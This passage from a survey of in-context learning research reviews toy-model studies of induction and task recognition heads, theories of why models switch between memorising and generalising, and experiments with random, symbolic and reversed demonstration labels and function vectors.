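The number of training tasks also affects whether a transformer keeps its ability to solve new problems as training continues. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reported that, with an intermediate number of tasks, a transformer learned to solve new regression problems and then forgot how. Between 2¹² and 2²⁰ tasks, it did not forget. Carroll and colleagues found the same rise and fall in two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters, which at first behaved like ridge regression and later specialised in their training tasks. Other researchers had already seen in-context learning fade in classification tasks. This fading is called *transient in-context learning*, and it is the reverse of "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples before it finds a general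 rule.

### The Markov-chain study

These experiments compare a model's outputs with formulas but don't show how the network produces those outputs. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the mechanisms in a two-layer transformer trained on Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Their chains had ten possible symbols, called states, and a table of the probabilities of transitions between states.

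Each training sequence came from one of K chains, whose tables were drawn at random before training and kept the same throughout. The network had to predict every next state without being told which chain the sequence came from. Generalisation was tested on sequences from newly drawn chains.

A network could memorise the K tables and work out which one applies, or it could estimate the probabilities from the text. In either case, it could use how often each state occurs or how often one state follows another. Gibson and colleagues wrote down an ideal predictor for each of these four strategies. In the table, μ is the current state and τ is a possible next state.

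| Strategy | What it takes from the text | Probability that τ comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | How often τ has occurred, n(τ), among n states | (n(τ) + 1) ÷ (n + 10) |
| Generalise from pairs | How often τ has followed μ, m(μ→τ), out of the n(μ) times that anything has | (m(μ→τ) + 1) ÷ (n(μ) + 10) |
| Memorise, and identify the chain from single states | A weight wₖ for each stored chain, proportional to the product of its probabilities for the single states | Σ wₖ Tₖ(μ→τ) |
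| Memorise, and identify the chain from pairs | A weight wₖ for each stored chain, proportional to its probability for the first state times those for all the transitions | Σ wₖ Tₖ(μ→τ) |

Tₖ(μ→τ) is the transition probability in stored chain k. The two memorising predictors perform the inference Xie and colleagues described, but over stored chains instead of concepts.

The researchers tracked the network's strategy through training by comparing its predictions with these four. Nearly every network began by generalising from single states, and what happened next depended on K. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network then memorised its training chains, identifying them first from single states and gradually from pairs. It never learned to predict new chains properly. With more than 94, it abruptly began to generalise from pairs, which is the best possible strategy for new chains. If K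 was still below roughly 7,000, the network eventually memorised its training chains and stopped generalising. Above 7,000, it should generalise indefinitely.

The lower threshold was observed directly, but the upper one is an extrapolation. The period of generalisation got longer as K increased, and the upper threshold is the value of K at which a curve fitted to this trend becomes infinite. As a check, extending the trend in the fraction of its chains that a network memorised to zero gave about 5,000. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but no finite training run can show that a network will never memorise.

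**Counting what follows.** To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues ablated one internal connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. Networks that generalise from pairs used an *induction head*, a circuit that earlier researchers had found in large language models. It consists of two attention heads in successive layers. The first head copies the previous state into each position, alongside that position's own state. The second head attends to positions whose stored previous state matches the current state, and averages those positions' own states.

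In the sequence 4 7 1 4 2 4 7 4, the current state is the final 4. The induction head attends to the states that followed the three earlier 4s, which are 7, 2 and 7. The ideal predictor in the table gives 7 a probability of (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 10), or 0.23, against 0.15 for 2 and 0.08 for each of the other states. The added 1 and 10 matter less as the sequence gets longer. The same circuit can copy a name or a number from earlier in a prompt. After a second "Marta's badge number is", it would attend to the token that followed those words the first time.

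Each head is useful only if the other works, so it is not obvious how training finds this arrangement. Gibson and colleagues studied a simplified network with eight parameters, besides those for position, and found two weak statistical biases that push training toward it. In these random chains, for example, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to be the one just before the current state, which pushes the first head to attend to the preceding state. The two heads strengthen slowly until they are good enough to help each other, and then the error falls sharply. When the researchers altered the data to remove the bias toward the preceding state, the first head's attention to that state grew, as their theory predicted, with the square of training time instead of linearly.

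**Identifying a stored chain.** Networks that memorise used a different circuit, which the researchers call a *task recognition head*. The first layer turns each neighbouring pair of states into a vector. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages these vectors, and the last feed-forward block combines the average with the current state to produce a prediction:

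φ = average of λ(previous state, state), prediction = ψ(current state, φ)

The function λ must be nonlinear. If it only added a contribution from each state, the average would preserve how often each state occurred but not which state followed which.

The researchers then took the average vector φ from a sequence from chain B and patched it into the network while the network was processing a sequence from chain A. The network switched to chain B's transition probabilities. So φ is enough to determine which stored chain the network uses, much like the function vectors extracted from large language models. Further tests suggested that φ encodes how probable each stored chain is rather than the transition frequencies.

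Specifying a new chain takes much more information than selecting a stored one. Selecting one of 64 stored chains takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits, equivalent to six yes-or-no answers. A new ten-state chain has 90 free numbers, because each state has ten transition probabilities that must add up to one, leaving nine free. Even at a coarse seven bits per number, specifying them takes 630 bits.

The ideal predictors need different amounts of text. In a comparison with 128 stored chains, identifying the chain from pairs came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while generalising from pairs needed about 10,000 to become comparable. Identifying the chain takes so few states only because the network has already stored the chains during training. To choose among 64 chains, it needs the equivalent of 64 × 90 = 5,760 numbers in its weights.

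This requirement helps to explain the upper threshold. Seven thousand chains would require 630,000 numbers, but a network of the size Gibson and colleagues describe has only about 90,000 weights. In a stripped-down version of the task recognition head, the limit depended mainly on the size of φ and the depth of the final feed-forward block. Removing one layer from that block lowered the limit tenfold. The bottleneck therefore seems to be more in turning an identified chain into the right probabilities than in identifying the chain.

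The lower threshold has another cause. Memorising takes longer with more chains, but an induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. Whichever circuit first makes useful predictions gets more influence over the output, which slows the training of the other. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit developed. Slowing the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by telling the network which chain it was reading, raised the threshold tenfold. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains and differing only in their random starting points, some formed an induction head early and the rest did not form one during the experiment.

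### Why one strategy replaces another

A race explains which circuit appears first, but not why a network would later give up a strategy that works. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat a network in training as if it were weighing two hypotheses, a memorising predictor and a generalising one, with

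log odds of memorising = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

N is the amount of training so far. ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex that predictor is. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and raised each estimate to a power β before taking the difference. They fitted only α, β and γ to the network's behaviour.

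Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Memorising gives lower error on the training tasks, and as N grows this advantage eventually outweighs its greater complexity. More tasks make memorising more complex and can reduce its advantage, so the switch comes later. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time of the switch, which should grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. It did in experiments, although the last few switches came later than predicted.

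Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn. With only three constants, it accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions in regression, averaged over many configurations. It did about as well in the other two settings on other measures. Carroll and colleagues independently reached a similar explanation, using a measure of complexity taken from the trained network itself.

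The formula gives a single set of odds for each training set-up, so it cannot explain why Gibson and colleagues' networks split into two groups at 94 chains. It also leaves some doubt about whether generalisation can be permanent. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with large numbers of tasks, where earlier work had reported none, though they note that the switch could take arbitrarily long if the two predictors became almost identical. Gibson and colleagues expect generalisation to be permanent for a different reason: the network runs out of room to memorise.

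Researchers also disagree over whether to call this generalisation "Bayesian". The 2023 regression study called it "non-Bayesian" because the best predictor for a finite set of training tasks is the one that memorises them. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that ridge regression is Bayesian too, with a prior over all the tasks that could have been drawn. The question is therefore which prior a network's behaviour reflects.

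#### Strategies that share parts

Competing strategies within a network can also cooperate. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. ("Coopetition" is a game theory term for cooperation between rivals.) Each prompt contained two labelled characters and a third to label, which was always of the same kind as one of the other two. Every kind of character kept its label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training.

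Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt to test whether the networks took their answers from the prompt or from training. Early in training, the networks gave the swapped label. Later, they gave the label from training. This later strategy still depended on the prompt, because the networks did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from it. They had stored which label goes with which character and used this knowledge to pick the right label out of the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this *context-constrained in-weights learning*. It does not fit neatly under either pointer use or internal state, because the weights determine which item to take and the prompt supplies it.

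Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, but the first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token, as in an induction circuit, to attending to their own position. Putting the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour, as long as the circuit had already formed.

The shared heads explain why in-context learning appeared at all, even though another strategy later replaced it. Networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made very slow progress, but they learned quickly when given the second-layer weights from a network that had ended up relying on memory. The memory-based strategy thus helped build the circuit that in-context learning needed, and later took over that circuit.

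Finding an induction head in a network therefore does not prove that the network is learning from the prompt. Gibson and colleagues found something similar with the task recognition head. In their simplified network, which had no induction head, this circuit memorised the training chains when there were few of them, but could predict new chains when there were many and φ was large enough.

Singh and colleagues also found that in-context learning persisted when the prompt contained the exact drawing to be labelled, instead of the usual different drawing of the same character. Using the identical drawing made matching easier and removed memory's advantage. The change also worked in 12-layer transformers.

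#### Forgetting what is stored

Training can also move a model in the opposite direction, towards the prompt and away from its weights. Lee (2025), in *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting*, analysed linear regression in a single-layer transformer simplified to two parameters, α and κ. The model's estimate of the task is proportional to

α**μ** + κ**w**

where **μ** is the average of all possible training tasks and **w** is the task in the demonstrations. A large α means that the model relies on what the tasks have in common, which Lee identifies with task recognition. A large κ means that it relies on the demonstrations, or task learning.

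Both κ and α grew at first. Later, κ kept growing while α shrank to zero, so the model eventually stopped using what it had learned about tasks in general. Lee calls this *prior forgetting*. It is harmless when the demonstrations are right, as they always were in training, but in the tests the demonstrations came from one task and the question from another task with the same average. Error on these tests fell and then rose as training went on, and a more realistic transformer showed the same pattern.

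The contrast with transient in-context learning probably comes from the training data. In Lee's set-up, every prompt has a newly drawn task, so there is no fixed set of tasks to memorise, and the demonstrations are always a better guide than the average. Singh and colleagues trained their networks on the same labels repeatedly, which made memorising the labels useful.

### What a prompt can and cannot change

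Training gave each of these models particular weights. A more general question is what any transformer could do if its weights were fixed and its prompt could be anything.

Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, begins with a limit. Adding a prompt in front of a user's text cannot change how an attention head distributes its attention within that text. This also applies to prefix-tuning, a method that puts specially trained vectors in front of the text in place of words. Because softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, new positions in front reduce all the old weights by the same factor. For a single head this gives

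output with prefix = (1 − a) × output without prefix + a × contribution of prefix

where a is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. If a head gives "Japan" a weight of 0.6 and "Italy" 0.3, a prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 0.3 and 0.15. "Japan" still has twice as much as "Italy", whatever the prefix contains. Training the weights could reverse that preference.

Adding something to a head's output can be enough to bring out a skill the model already has, so the result is less restrictive than it sounds. This is consistent with prompts mainly selecting among existing skills. In deeper networks, changing the first layer's output also changes the input to later layers, so the effects can build up. The equation is exact only when the prefix leaves the vectors for the user's text unchanged.

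Petrov goes on to prove that a transformer can be a *universal in-context approximator*, a single model that can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as desired, given the right prompt. Prompting is therefore not strictly weaker than training, although the limit seemed to imply that it was. The weights are the same for every function, and greater precision doesn't require more of them, so the prompt has to provide the extra detail.

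The two results are compatible because universality doesn't require changing how attention is distributed within the user's text. One can think of the prompt as a table of sample inputs and the target function's values at those inputs. The new input attends to nearby entries, and the head averages their values. With suitable entries, this approximates any smooth function.

Petrov proved the same for recurrent networks, which have no attention, by writing a compiler that translates programs into network weights. LSTMs are recurrent networks, so the theorem is consistent with their success in Xie and colleagues' experiments but does not explain it.

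These are proofs that suitable weights exist. They do not show that training on ordinary text would produce such weights, or that anyone could find the right prompt for a given model. But they do refute the claim that a model with fixed weights can only select from what it has stored.

### From small models to large ones

Large language models may not work in the same way, and they clearly differ from the toy models in some respects. Gibson and colleagues drew each chain independently, so knowing one is no help with another. Natural tasks have parts in common, and an experiment on unrelated chains cannot test Li and colleagues' structured task hypothesis, which proposes that models combine such tasks. Xie and colleagues thought that a model might handle some unseen concepts by recombining familiar meanings and grammatical patterns, but they left the idea for later work.

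The thresholds also don't carry over to models trained on web text. Figures such as 94 and 7,000 apply to one small network and one kind of data, and nobody knows how to count the "tasks" in web text. The effect of model size is uncertain too. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, wider feed-forward blocks made networks memorise more, but *In-Context Benign Overfitting* argues that larger models improve both at retrieving tasks from pretraining and at learning new ones. A strict trade-off between retrieving old tasks and learning new ones may therefore be partly due to limited capacity.

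Some evidence suggests that strategies also come and go in real language models. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found that the ability to do in-context learning with arbitrary new tokens, for which a model has no stored associations, appeared early in pretraining and then quickly disappeared. The finding concerns only this demanding form of in-context learning, since GPT-3 and its successors can still learn in context. In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, Chan et al. (2025) started from a simple model that switches between a predictor based on the weights and one based on the prompt. Its behaviour matched that of a transformer trained on the same artificial data. They then brought out either kind of behaviour in a large language model by fine-tuning it on various collections of prompts, but this shows what such a model can learn to do, not what it does by default.

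A more direct challenge to the Bayesian account comes from a test of the martingale property. If the order of the items in a prompt carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's current forecast equals the average of the forecasts it would make after one more item, weighted by how probable it considers each possible item. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites research in which large models violated this property, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. An approximate Bayesian predictor would also fail the test, so a model that fails could still do roughly what Xie and colleagues describe. But their theorem assumes a perfect model of the training text, and no real model is perfect.

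Researchers first identified induction heads in large language models, so the toy version simplifies something known to exist. Gibson and colleagues say that no one has yet found a circuit corresponding to the task recognition head in a large model, although large models do form vectors that represent tasks.

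## Experiments that change the prompt

Researchers can also study a model by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. They don't need the weights or activations, so they can test commercial models as well as open ones. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) calls this work behavioural science and distinguishes it from prompt engineering, the search for a prompt that works well on one task. One advantage over experiments on people is that a researcher can repeat a test on the same model with one detail changed.

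Most of these experiments change the labels in the demonstrations to separate task recognition, which is pointer use applied to a whole task, from task learning.

### One task, four changes

Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The prompt contains labelled reviews, such as "A clever, joyful film: positive" and "Two hours of boredom: negative", and ends with "A warm and funny story:". Both task recognition and task learning lead to the answer "positive", so a correct answer doesn't distinguish them. The table shows how a model that used only task recognition or only task learning should answer after each change to the prompt.

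| Change | What the demonstrations look like | Task recognition alone | Task learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | A coin toss decides whether each review gets "positive" or "negative" | "positive" | A guess, because there is no pattern to learn |
| Symbols | Positive reviews get "foo" and negative ones "bar" | A guess between "foo" and "bar" | "foo" |
| Reversed labels | Positive reviews get "negative" and negative ones "positive" | "positive" | "negative" |
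| More demonstrations | A hundred correctly labelled reviews instead of four | Little change once the task is clear | Continued improvement |

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out that random and reversed labels test different things, although they look similar. With random labels, the ordinary answer still counts as correct, whereas with reversed labels the model is supposed to pick up the new pairing. Some researchers still score reversed-label tests by the ordinary labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations perfectly gets 0%. Others score by the reversed labels and would give the same model 100%.

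### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones did little harm. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3's 175 billion, on as many as 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, and the average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Models still scored higher with randomly labeled demonstrations than with none.

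Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the texts in the demonstrations with unrelated sentences, scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted a label from the text in the usual way, but by at most 2 points with a method that computes how probable the text is given each label. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model the possible labels, the sort of text to expect and how to lay out the answer. We would expect this from task recognition.

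But a model that does learn from the pairings could give the same result if it starts with a strong expectation about what the labels mean. In the earlier example of Bayesian inference, the model favoured the ordinary meaning by 9 to 1, and each demonstration changed those odds by a factor of three. If half of sixteen demonstrations have the right label and half have the wrong one, the changes cancel out, and the model still answers "positive" with a probability of 0.9.

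Min and colleagues also tried labels that are always wrong, which are a better test because they don't cancel out. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement it had gained from correct demonstrations. A wrong answer to one question gives little information about the answer to the next, which makes this result less striking. In classification, where the same labels recur and a model could learn the wrong pairing, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points, though it still did better than without demonstrations.

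Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label experiment on nine classification tasks and came to the opposite conclusion. They used models from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families and recorded both accuracy and the probability of the correct label. Suppose the correct label is "positive", and a model gives it a probability of 0.95 when the labels in the prompt are correct and 0.55 when they are random. Its accuracy doesn't change, but the logarithm of the probability, called the *log likelihood*, falls from −0.05 to −0.60.

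Random labels lowered the log likelihood that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the right label on all nine tasks. On SST-2, a standard collection of film reviews, the average drop was 0.51, equivalent to cutting the right label's probability by about 40%. Log likelihoods on SST-2 also fell for all four Falcon models, but only Falcon-40B lost much accuracy.

The choice of models and tasks explains more of the disagreement. Kossen and colleagues found that the harm from random labels grew with the number of demonstrations and the size of the model, while Min and colleagues mostly used 16 demonstrations and had only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. Some of Min and colleagues' models performed close to chance on many classification tasks even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly make them worse. Their broader claim that models don't learn the pairing of inputs and labels does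 not hold, although their measurements are valid for the conditions they tested.

Pan and colleagues saw a similar trend on 16 classification datasets. With small models and eight demonstrations, correct and random labels gave similar scores. The gap grew with larger models and more demonstrations, because scores with correct labels improved while scores with random labels stayed flat. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing, so recognising these tasks doesn't require a large model.

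### Labels without a meaning

When the labels are symbols, recognising the task isn't enough to choose the right one. Pan and colleagues tested this on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, an open family of models from Meta, using numbers as labels in their main experiment. Small models did about equally badly regardless of the number of demonstrations, while the largest improved steadily with more. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and OPT at 66 billion did as well as they had with ordinary labels. LLaMA-65B also improved but didn't quite reach its score with ordinary labels.

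Symbols still carry some meaning. Pan and colleagues noticed that models associated "0" with negative sentiment, so they randomly reassigned numbers to classes for each test question. Numbers and letters also worked better than signs such as "@" and "#", perhaps because they are more common in training text. The prompts with symbols also left out the natural-language wording that hinted at the task, so a gap between ordinary labels and symbols can come from the missing wording as well as from the labels.

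Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran similar tests with "foo" and "bar" on several families of models from OpenAI and Google. The size a model needed to score above chance depended on the task. Even small models did so on film reviews. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion.

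Success with symbols shows that the model uses the pairings, but it may still classify the review as it always does and learn only the new names, as in the relabelling experiments by Li and colleagues. Two other tests make this explanation less likely. Wei and colleagues found that large enough models could learn linear classification, where the classes have no familiar meaning to rename. Kossen and colleagues took private messages that two of the researchers had sent each other and had models identify the writer of each. All but one of the models did better than guessing. A model might already know how writers differ in general, but it could have learned how these two differ only from the demonstrations.

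### Reversed labels

Reversing the demonstration labels tests the two explanations against each other. Wei and colleagues gave models 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers by the ordinary labels, averaging over several two-class tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, scored 90.3% with correct demonstrations and 22.5% with reversed ones. If it had reversed every answer it gave with correct demonstrations, it would have scored 9.7%. The largest PaLM model fell to 31% with reversed demonstrations. Smaller models lost some accuracy but often stayed at or above 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the familiar meaning of a label emerges with scale.

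These models differ in more than size. Wei and colleagues grouped the largest GPT-3 with the "small" models, despite its 175 billion parameters, because it only fell to about 50%. This makes the link with size partly circular. OpenAI had not disclosed the size of text-davinci-002 and had trained it differently. The comparison within PaLM isolates the effect of size better because its three versions had the same training data and method.

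Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on written instructions, never fell clearly below 50% with reversed labels. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, however, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points. The extra training apparently helped the model learn new labels but also made it rely more on the meanings of familiar ones. This is a reason not to treat tests with symbols and tests with reversed labels as measures of the same ability.

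Kossen and colleagues agreed that models can follow reversed labels but doubted that they fully overcome their earlier preferences. They added demonstrations until the prompt was full. Accuracy, scored by the reversed labels, rose well above chance, but the models' predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and that gap stopped closing. Telling a model that the labels were reversed helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference when there were many. Arbitrary labels such as "A" and "B" were easier to learn than reversed ones, and it didn't matter which letter stood for "positive".

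The disagreement is partly about the word "override". Wei and colleagues say a model has overridden the usual meaning when its accuracy falls below 50%, while Kossen and colleagues require that enough contrary examples remove the old preference altogether. Giving the reversed label 77.5% of the time, as text-davinci-002 did, meets only the first standard. But Kossen and colleagues also reported that smaller models changed their predictions, which contradicts Wei and colleagues' account of those models.

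Kossen and colleagues called the effect of training permanent, but they inferred this from a plateau in prompts that were short by current standards. Later models accept prompts hundreds of times longer. Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which very large numbers of demonstrations overcame biases from training.

Reversed labels still cause errors in small models given few demonstrations. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight ordinary demonstrations and 47.4% after eight reversed ones. The prompts also included an instruction to classify the sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", which conflicts with the reversed demonstrations and probably made them harder to follow. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners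 for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone also did badly when "yes" and "no" were swapped, and fine-tuning did much better.

Krishna Kumar's main argument rests on a "semantic override rate" of zero across all the models. The rate measures how often an answer matches both the true label and the reversed one. No answer can be both "positive" and "negative", so the rate would be zero for any model, even one that had learned the reversal perfectly. The accuracies are more informative than this rate.

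### Newer models and longer prompts

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 on nine formal tasks, such as checking whether a string contains a certain pattern or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. The examples avoided familiar labels and, as far as possible, natural language. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 demonstrations per prompt.

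Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, far more than Min and colleagues typically used. Given enough examples, prompts with random words as instructions did about as well as prompts with real instructions. That is hard to explain if the prompt only had to identify a task the models had already learned. But accuracy varied widely between tasks. At their best settings, the models averaged 94% on pattern matching, where deliberate labelling errors limited the maximum score to 95%, but only 63% on solving mazes. A simple machine with a fixed number of states can do both. On adding up transactions at a vending machine, the models never averaged more than 16%.

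De Wynter's answer to the title question is that in-context learning counts as learning, but a weak form of it. The standard is

Pr(error on new inputs ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the error the researcher will tolerate and δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. De Wynter requires this to hold even when the new inputs come from a different distribution than the demonstrations, and accuracy fell as the two distributions moved apart. The fall was steepest when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. This is a stricter requirement than in the usual theory of learning, where examples and test inputs come from the same distribution. The conventional classifiers in the study also got worse on shifted inputs in every task but one, so the models' failure here doesn't set them apart from programs that uncontroversially learn.

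Liu's study also examined the effect of labels, using six base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Random labels reduced accuracy. On a task with four animals as labels, accuracy was 78 to 92% with balanced, correct demonstrations and 45 to 73% with randomly labelled ones.

Identical labels reduced accuracy much more. When all eight reviews in the prompt had the same label and the correct answer for the test review was the other label, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. Liu calls this *fixation*. A single demonstration with the missing label could eliminate fixation if it came last, but had no effect if it came first. Kossen and colleagues had also found that later demonstrations have more influence. When a prompt contained equal numbers of demonstrations with ordinary and reversed labels, models tended to follow whichever pairing came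 second.

Liu then labelled descriptions of animals with five nonsense words. The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog" when the description was of a dog. Liu argues that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers, and that this conflicts with Xie and colleagues' Bayesian account. The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful, because someone who saw eight animals labelled with nonsense words would also expect a nonsense word next. Eight identical labels are also good evidence that the answer is always the same, as Liu acknowledges.

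The low probability of "dog" is also weak evidence that the prompt suppressed the model's knowledge. In the version with four animals, models with no demonstrations gave the right animal a probability of about 0.2% or less, yet ranked it above the other three in 80 to 95% of cases. The models could usually identify the animal, but nothing in the prompt indicated that the answer should be a one-word label.

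There is less evidence on models that write out their reasoning before answering. De Wynter excluded them, but predicted that they would do better and still vary between tasks. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models that take both images and text on altered pictures whose correct answers contradicted what the models had learned in training. Going from no demonstrations to 16 greatly raised the probability of the correct answer on these pictures but hardly changed it on real ones. Written reasoning brought no consistent gain. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL matched the ordinary one, while reasoning helped a small Gemma-4 model but did not reliably help the 31-billion-parameter one.

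*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that reasoning models outscored other models of similar size when the demonstrations included worked solutions, perhaps because their own reasoning helped them extract a procedure from the examples. Neither study directly replicates the reversed-label test on film reviews. In such a test, a reasoning model could write "the labels seem to be swapped" and then apply that rule. A good score would show that it can find and use the rule with the help of its own notes, but not that it can follow the demonstrations in a single step.

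### What accuracy can establish

Experiments that reverse the labels in the demonstrations support the firmest conclusion. If a model's accuracy, scored against the original labels, drops far below 50%, its answers must depend on how the demonstrations pair texts with labels, because ignoring the pairing would have left its accuracy unchanged.

A score near 50%, such as Llama-3.1-8B's 47.4%, is much harder to interpret. The model might be guessing on every review, or it might be following the reversed labels on half of the reviews and the ordinary meanings on the other half. A researcher could tell which by repeating the test with other demonstrations to see whether the same reviews get the same answers, or by looking at the probabilities.

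A large drop in accuracy also isn't reliable evidence of better learning. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers another explanation for why larger models react more to wrong labels. In its theoretical analysis, small models rely mainly on the most important features of the input, while large models cover more features and so are more easily affected by noise. This could explain why larger models lose more accuracy with random labels, which contain no rule to learn. It fits text-davinci-002 less well, since that model gave the reversed answer most of the time.

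Rising accuracy doesn't show which mechanism a model uses either. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* compared transformers with state-space models, which compress the text they have read into a state of fixed size and need no attention heads. Both learned reversed labels, and their accuracy rose similarly with more demonstrations, though transformers gained the most.

Part of such a rise may come from learning the answer format. In de Wynter's study, models given examples but no instructions averaged 9% accuracy on one maze task with two examples and 77% with a hundred. The study counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and these were common with two examples, so some of the improvement came from better formatting.

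Better controls can rule out some of these explanations. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) includes prompts that keep the layout and labels but replace the reviews with neutral statements of fact, to separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. When software picks demonstrations similar to the test text, the most similar ones often have the same label as the test text. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) therefore compares the language model with a simple program that copies the labels of the nearest examples. It also tests label definitions that conflict with the demonstrations, to see which the model follows. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compares all of a model's probabilities with those of an ideal predictor, which is a stricter test than checking only the top answer.

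A model that scores zero accuracy may still have worked out the right answers. Liu applied the final output step to the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B and found the correct animal there almost every time, even when identical labels in the prompt made all the final answers wrong. In those cases, later layers had replaced the correct answer. Two other studies suggest that the influences these experiments try to separate are also partly separate inside the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the two abilities to different attention heads. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) identified a set of heads in three models that accounts for how they follow demonstrations, but not for the influence of a label's ordinary meaning.

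## Interventions on how a model represents the task

If demonstrations show a model which task to do, that information has to reach the position where the model produces its answer. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd and colleagues, 2024) show that researchers can extract the information at that position and insert it while the model processes another prompt. For example, a vector taken from prompts about antonyms makes a model give antonyms for new words without demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues took their vector from the residual stream and called it a *task vector*. Todd and colleagues built theirs from the outputs of a small set of attention heads and called it a *function vector*.

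### Extracting and inserting a function vector

Todd and colleagues' method begins by finding the heads that carry the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, illustrate it with the clean prompt "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean →", where the answer is "Dirty", and the corrupted prompt "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean →". The corrupted prompt has the same layout, but its pairs no longer have a common relation. The steps are:

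1. Run the model on many clean prompts for a task, and average each head's output at the last position. Call this average **ā**.
2. Run the model on corrupted prompts, replacing the output **a** of one head at a time with its average. The head's causal effect is the gain in the probability of the correct answer: p(answer | corrupted prompt, **a** := **ā**) − p(answer | corrupted prompt).
3. Average these effects over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest ones.
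4. For the task of interest, add up the average outputs of those heads. The sum is the function vector **v**.
5. Give the model a prompt without demonstrations, such as "Simple →", and add the vector to the residual stream at the last position: **h** + α**v**.

In the four models that Opiełka and colleagues tested, most heads had almost no effect in step 2 and a few had a large one. Step 5 does not specify the layer or the strength α. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, try a range of both and report the best accuracy, so a good result only shows that the vector works for at least one combination of layer and strength.

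*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes a method of choosing heads for function vectors that takes less compute than causal selection. It predicts what each head would add to the residual stream from that head's average behaviour, then picks the heads that depart most from the prediction. Function vectors built from these departures transferred tasks about as accurately as those from causal selection.

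The vector is the same size regardless of the number of demonstrations, and averaging over prompts with different word pairs removes most information specific to any one pair. The new prompt supplies only the word "simple", so if the model answers "complex", that word must have come from its weights, and the vector can only have specified which relation to apply. The model therefore seems to condense the demonstrations into a vector that selects a task, which is pointer use.

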